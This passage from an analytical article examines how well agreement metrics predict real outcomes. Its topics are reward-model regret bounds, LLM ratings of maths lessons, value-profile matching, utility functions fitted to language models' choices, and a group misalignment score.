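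The highest pooled correlation was 0.473, while the threshold for 32 candidates is 0.954. Even with the real outcomes, every score except one MMRV allowed the largest possible loss, and that one lowered the limit only to 0.992. In 30 of the 70 cases, the reward model's actual results were worse than those from always returning the same answer number, such as the seventh, with the number chosen in hindsight. Since the numbering is arbitrary, that rule is little better than choosing at random.

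### Are worst cases typical?

One objection to this limit is that real evaluators don't arrange their errors to do as much harm as possible, and Viola's results support the objection when errors are random. If each score is the real outcome plus independent, normally distributed noise of size σ, the limit on regret implied by the correlation shrinks in proportion to σ. The expected regret shrinks at least as fast as σ², as long as the outcomes don't cluster too tightly. This is because small errors change a choice only when two candidates are about σ apart or closer. As σ falls, such pairs become rarer and choosing the wrong one causes less regret.

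In simulations on nine real outcome tables, the limit on regret implied by the correlation was 31 times the average regret with noise of 0.08 and 180 times with noise of 0.01. For the MMRV, the ratio rose only from 4.6 to 6.5. The correlation's limit therefore overstates regret most when the evaluator is accurate.

Hubert Brogden's 1949 work on hiring, cited by Viola, gives a more useful estimate of the typical case. It showed that if test scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, the average gain from selecting by the test is proportional to the correlation between them. If that model held for RewardBench 2, picking the top scorer would achieve on average 87% of the gain from perfect selection, even though the same correlation gives no useful bound on regret in the worst case.

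When choosing an answer for each task, however, this estimate needs the correlation within tasks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27, and choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain over random choice. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge that gave every answer the average reference score for its prompt would therefore have a pooled correlation of √0.81 = 0.9, but its choices within each prompt would be random.

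This loss could have been larger, and part of it was easy to fix. The judge gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. When Landesberg had it compare the two answers directly, the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%, though the pairs tested included some easy ones.

Systematic errors can also make an evaluator harmful. One version of Li and colleagues' simulator had a correlation of 0.834 with real outcomes, but choosing a policy for each task by the simulator's scores lost 19.7 points on average, compared with 9.7 for using the best overall policy for every task. The evaluator did worse than that rule in four of the eleven validations that published both tables.

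A score with a tight worst-case limit isn't necessarily the best predictor of actual regret either. Viola ranked the evaluators in each audit by each agreement score and compared these rankings with the ranking by actual regret. The table gives the Kendall coefficient for each comparison, where higher is better.

| Audit | Pearson | MMRV | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation systems | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
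| Training datasets | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Reward models | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Network designs | 0.35 | −0.04 | Not reported |

Pairwise accuracy has a looser guarantee than the MMRV, but it was clearly the better predictor for reward models. This is probably because the answers being ranked were either right or wrong. Every misranked pair then has a gap of 1, so weighting mistakes by the size of the gap, as the MMRV does, doesn't help. A single misranking also gives an answer the largest possible violation, so an answer misranked once adds as much to the MMRV as one misranked many times.

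The worst-case limits are too optimistic in one respect, because they treat the published outcomes as exact and cover only the published tasks. Viola calculates that extending a five-point guarantee to new tasks with 95% confidence takes 120 randomly chosen tasks, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes on them. The robot validations with full tables have at most 17 tasks. The four robot experiments with reported trial counts also have so few real trials, and therefore such uncertain success rates, that even a perfect evaluator couldn't give a five-point guarantee on the full set of tasks.

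Viola recommends publishing both tables, with the number of trials behind each outcome. Researchers who can't do this should publish the MMRV, the number of candidates, and each candidate's average outcome and average score. They should also state which decision they validated the evaluator for. None of the sources in the study does this in full.

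## Comparing a language model's values with people's

Researchers also use rank correlations and accuracy scores to test whether a language model's values match people's. They have the model rate things, make choices or give advice, then calculate how similar its responses are to people's ratings or choices. Few of these studies have anything like Viola's table of real outcomes. Without such data, a high score shows that the model agrees with people, but not that acting on its judgments would do any good.

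### Agreeing with experts and predicting learning

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate maths lessons, then compared the ratings with experts' scores and with how much the students learned.

The lessons came from a three-year study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in four US school districts. Trained observers had scored videos of the lessons on two established rubrics, with 63 observers using one and 19 using the other. The models read transcripts of lesson segments and rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with students' mistakes. Hardy and Kim measured learning by each teacher's value added, an estimate of how much the students improved over the year compared with what their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

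One study used Kendall's tau-b to compare each model's ranking of the lessons with the experts' ranking and with the ranking by value added. This avoids comparing raw scores, which people and models may use differently.

Models whose ratings agreed more with the experts' did not agree more with learning gains, and their ratings were often more negatively associated with learning. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another than with the experts' ratings. Hardy and Kim tried combining models by weighting each model's vote by its score on a test of teaching knowledge, and separately by counting only the cases where three models agreed. Neither method helped, and both often made agreement with learning worse. Models that reason before answering did no better than similar models that don't.

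A model can agree with experts, whose rankings agree somewhat with how much students learn, and still disagree with learning. Suppose students learned most in lesson A, then B, then C. The experts rank the lessons B, A, C, and a model ranks them B, C, A. The experts' tau with learning is 0.33, and so is the model's tau with the experts, but the model's tau with learning is −0.33. Counts of reversed pairs obey the triangle inequality, so without ties the model's tau with learning can be as low as the sum of the other two minus 1. Agreement with experts therefore guarantees positive agreement with learning only if those two coefficients add up to more than 1. Classroom ratings are probably much too noisy for the sum to be that high.

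Hardy and Kim also estimated how much a developer could gain by switching models or prompts. They measured the squared error between the models' ratings and value added, then split up the variation in that error by source. The choice of model accounted for 7% of it and the choice of prompt for 2%. With some of their interactions included, the total was about 15%. These estimates are uncertain, and the interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%.

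They attribute much of the error to training data the models share. The breakdown of squared error is weak evidence for this, because the two largest parts apart from the unexplained remainder, 19% and 14%, come from models erring differently on particular lessons. When the researchers tracked whether each rating was too high or too low, the part common to all models rose substantially, which fits their explanation better.

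This study comes closest to testing a link between score and harm, because it checks whether agreement with raters predicts agreement with the intended outcome. It doesn't test a decision, such as which teachers to coach, and tau can't measure how much learning a school would lose by following a model's ratings. Value added describes a teacher's whole year, while the model's ratings are based on part of one lesson, so even an excellent rater might have a low tau. To allow for this, Hardy and Kim included how well the experts' ratings agreed with learning as a baseline for two of the rating tasks.

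### Three measures of the same value profile

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested ways to make a model's advice reflect a particular user's values. They used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and tradition. They picked 152 people with varied value profiles from 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire. The model gave advice on dilemmas in which values conflict, and another language model scored from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed each value.

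They compared these scores with the user's profile in three ways, using only the values relevant to each dilemma. Spearman's correlation compares the order of the values. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares their relative weight. To compute it, we convert each set of scores into shares that add up to 1, which gives two distributions P and Q with an average M. Then

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

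where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far training moves a language model. JS is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Top-k overlap is the number of values in the top k of both sets, divided by the number in the top k of at least one.

The three-option example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose A, B and C are values that the user's profile weights at 10, 9 and 0, and two answers express them with the strengths our two agents gave the options.

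| Measure | Ordering 1 (9, 10, 0) | Ordering 2 (10, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| JS divergence (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.47 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.33 |

Spearman's correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so it scores the two answers the same. JS divergence takes size into account, but it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every score lowers the divergence for Ordering 2 from 0.47 to 0.04 without changing the preferences. This matters because a user's profile has negative scores for values below that person's average, and someone has to choose how to convert those scores into shares.

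Top-k overlap ignores both the order within the top k values and all the values below them. It can also be high by chance. If a dilemma involves only four values, any two sets of three overlap by at least 0.5. Without personalisation, the model's answers had an average top-3 overlap of 0.53.

None of these measures accounts for which values conflict. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart. An answer that expresses dependability instead of caring can get the same score as one that expresses dominance, even though dominance conflicts with caring.

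The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt described the user's whole profile. Another named only the two values that ranked highest on importance to the user and relevance to the dilemma combined, plus up to two relevant values that mattered less. Steering adds a direction associated with a value to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning trains a small add-on for each value. A language model also rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

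| Method | Spearman | JS divergence | Top-1 | Top-2 | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and selected values | 0.522 | 0.126 | 0.412 | 0.608 | 3.41 |
| Steering and selected values | 0.478 | 0.133 | 0.402 | 0.563 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.500 | 3.70 |
| Selected values in prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.500 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 3.46 |
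| Whole profile in prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 0.337 | 0.445 | 3.64 |
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 0.367 | 4.00 |

The similarity measures agree on the two best methods but not on the middle ranks. Among the methods that use the user's values, giving the model the whole profile is the worst by Spearman, JS divergence and top-2 overlap. But it does better than steering alone or fine-tuning alone by top-1 overlap, though it beats fine-tuning by only 0.002.

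The two metrics also disagreed for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Spearman correlation was slightly higher for steering with selected values than for selected values alone (0.543 vs 0.541), but JS divergence was lower, and so better, for selected values alone (0.128 vs 0.133). Selected values alone is probably the better choice, since steering lowered the logic rating from 3.49 to 2.74.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked people to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values. People's ratings correlated at 0.48 with the language model's. Putting selected values in the prompt raised the Spearman score from 0.131 to 0.372, but it raised people's ratings of those values by only 0.19 points on the six-point scale. The scales aren't directly comparable, but readers may barely notice a difference that looks large in the table.

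The study didn't test whether the advice was good for anyone. In one dilemma, a person must choose between a six-month residency and staying home, where older neighbours rely on them for medication deliveries. For a user who prized achievement and independence, every method that used the value profile recommended the residency. That fits the profile, but a missed delivery wouldn't affect the score. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a better match could do more harm when the advice is bad.

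### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred the utilities of 23 language models from their choices instead of asking for ratings. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and presented the options in both orders.

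They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed random number with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the means are 1 apart, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best explain the observed choices. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so it concentrates on outcomes that seem close in utility and have had few comparisons.

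The researchers tested the fit by using the utilities to predict held-out choices. Predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Those models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models by the cosine similarity of their mean utilities. This is the Pearson correlation without subtracting each list's average, so adding a constant to every score in a list can change it. With the raw scores from the running example, Ordering 2 has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true utilities but a correlation of −0.34. More capable models had more similar utilities, which the researchers think may be due to overlapping training data.

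The list of outcomes also affects the result, just as the coverage distribution affects EPIC. Nearly everyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. Adding more outcomes that everyone agrees are terrible would raise the correlation between almost any two agents, even if they disagree about everything else.

The people in these comparisons were simulated. Llama 3.3 70B answered as various politicians, and the resulting utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The researchers also simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from census data. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on the assembly's choices raised its agreement with the simulated majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that fine-tuning can move a model towards a chosen target, but not that the target matches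 what real citizens want.

Researchers can use fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country. Under this curve, one life from country Y is worth exp((b_Y − b_X)/a_X) lives from country X. A modest change in the slope a_X can change this rate greatly. For example, a utility gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 if a_X is 0.5, but about 100 if a_X is 0.25.

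### Whether the choices reflect stable preferences

Mazeika and colleagues' best evidence for stability is that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had similar utilities when the researchers changed the language, wording or option labels, added typing errors, or put the question in the middle of a long programming task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models on four kinds of outcome and also found a good fit, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

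A forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference. When models were unsure, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and point out that averaging over both orders of the options makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also cancel a meaningless bias toward A, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

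*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that inconsistent choices are noise around one set of utilities. If a model uses the orderings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No Thurstonian model can reproduce this cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean utility must win more than half the time. The paper found that inconsistencies remained when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed, and that several orderings predicted choices better than one.

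Numerical answers have a similar problem. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) applied tests like this to language models' estimates of what people want in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise those estimates.

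Even consistent choices may not predict what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, even though its utilities accurately predicted held-out choices.

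*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models said they would encourage with the values in their advice on 4,941 dilemmas. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first, while random labels scored about 0.30. Two of the other three models also scored lower when they reasoned first.

Macro-F1, the score used in this comparison, is the average of separate F1 scores for the labels "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage", so rare labels count as much as common ones. Suppose a model says it would encourage kindness in 90 of 100 dilemmas, discourage it in five and stay neutral in five, but its advice encourages kindness in all 100. The advice matches what the model said in 90% of the dilemmas, but macro-F1 is only 0.32. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored close to random on benevolence, a value it endorsed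 often.

These studies test whether stated values or fitted utilities predict further answers. None of them measures what happens when someone acts on those answers, so they don't show how much harm a given difference in utilities would cause.

### Scoring a group of agents

The measures so far compare two sets of values at a time. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for a group of people and AI systems that may agree on some matters and conflict on others. For each problem area, every agent has a goal and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares. Every pair of goals has a conflict value c, also from 0 to 1. The misalignment in an area is the average over all pairs of agents of

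c × √(w₁ × w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' weights. The overall score is the average over areas.

One case study involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The goals of all three hardly conflict when the customer buys groceries, but for household goods the system pushes impulse purchases that the customer wants to avoid.

| Pair | Conflict, groceries | Contribution | Conflict, household goods | Contribution |
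|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.09 | | 0.42 |

For example, the customer's weight for household goods is 0.6 and the recommender's is 1, so household goods contribute 0.9 × √0.6 = 0.70. The overall score is 0.26.

Breaking the score down by area and pair shows where the conflict is, which a single distance between the customer and the recommender would hide. But Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and conflict values for this example themselves, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't address how an agent's actions turn out for that agent. The score also doesn't show who loses, since it would be the same if the customer always got their way and the retailer lost out.

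Averaging over areas can hide a serious conflict, much as adding features did for CP-nets. Adding eight areas in which nobody disagrees would lower the shop's score from 0.26 to 0.05. Kierans and colleagues' other case study involves a self-driving car and a pedestrian, who may disagree about how to avoid eight kinds of event, from hitting the pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. If they conflict completely in all eight areas, the published weights give them a score of 0.21, lower than the shop's. The collision area alone would score 0.70, but the other seven lower the average because the pedestrian cares little about them.
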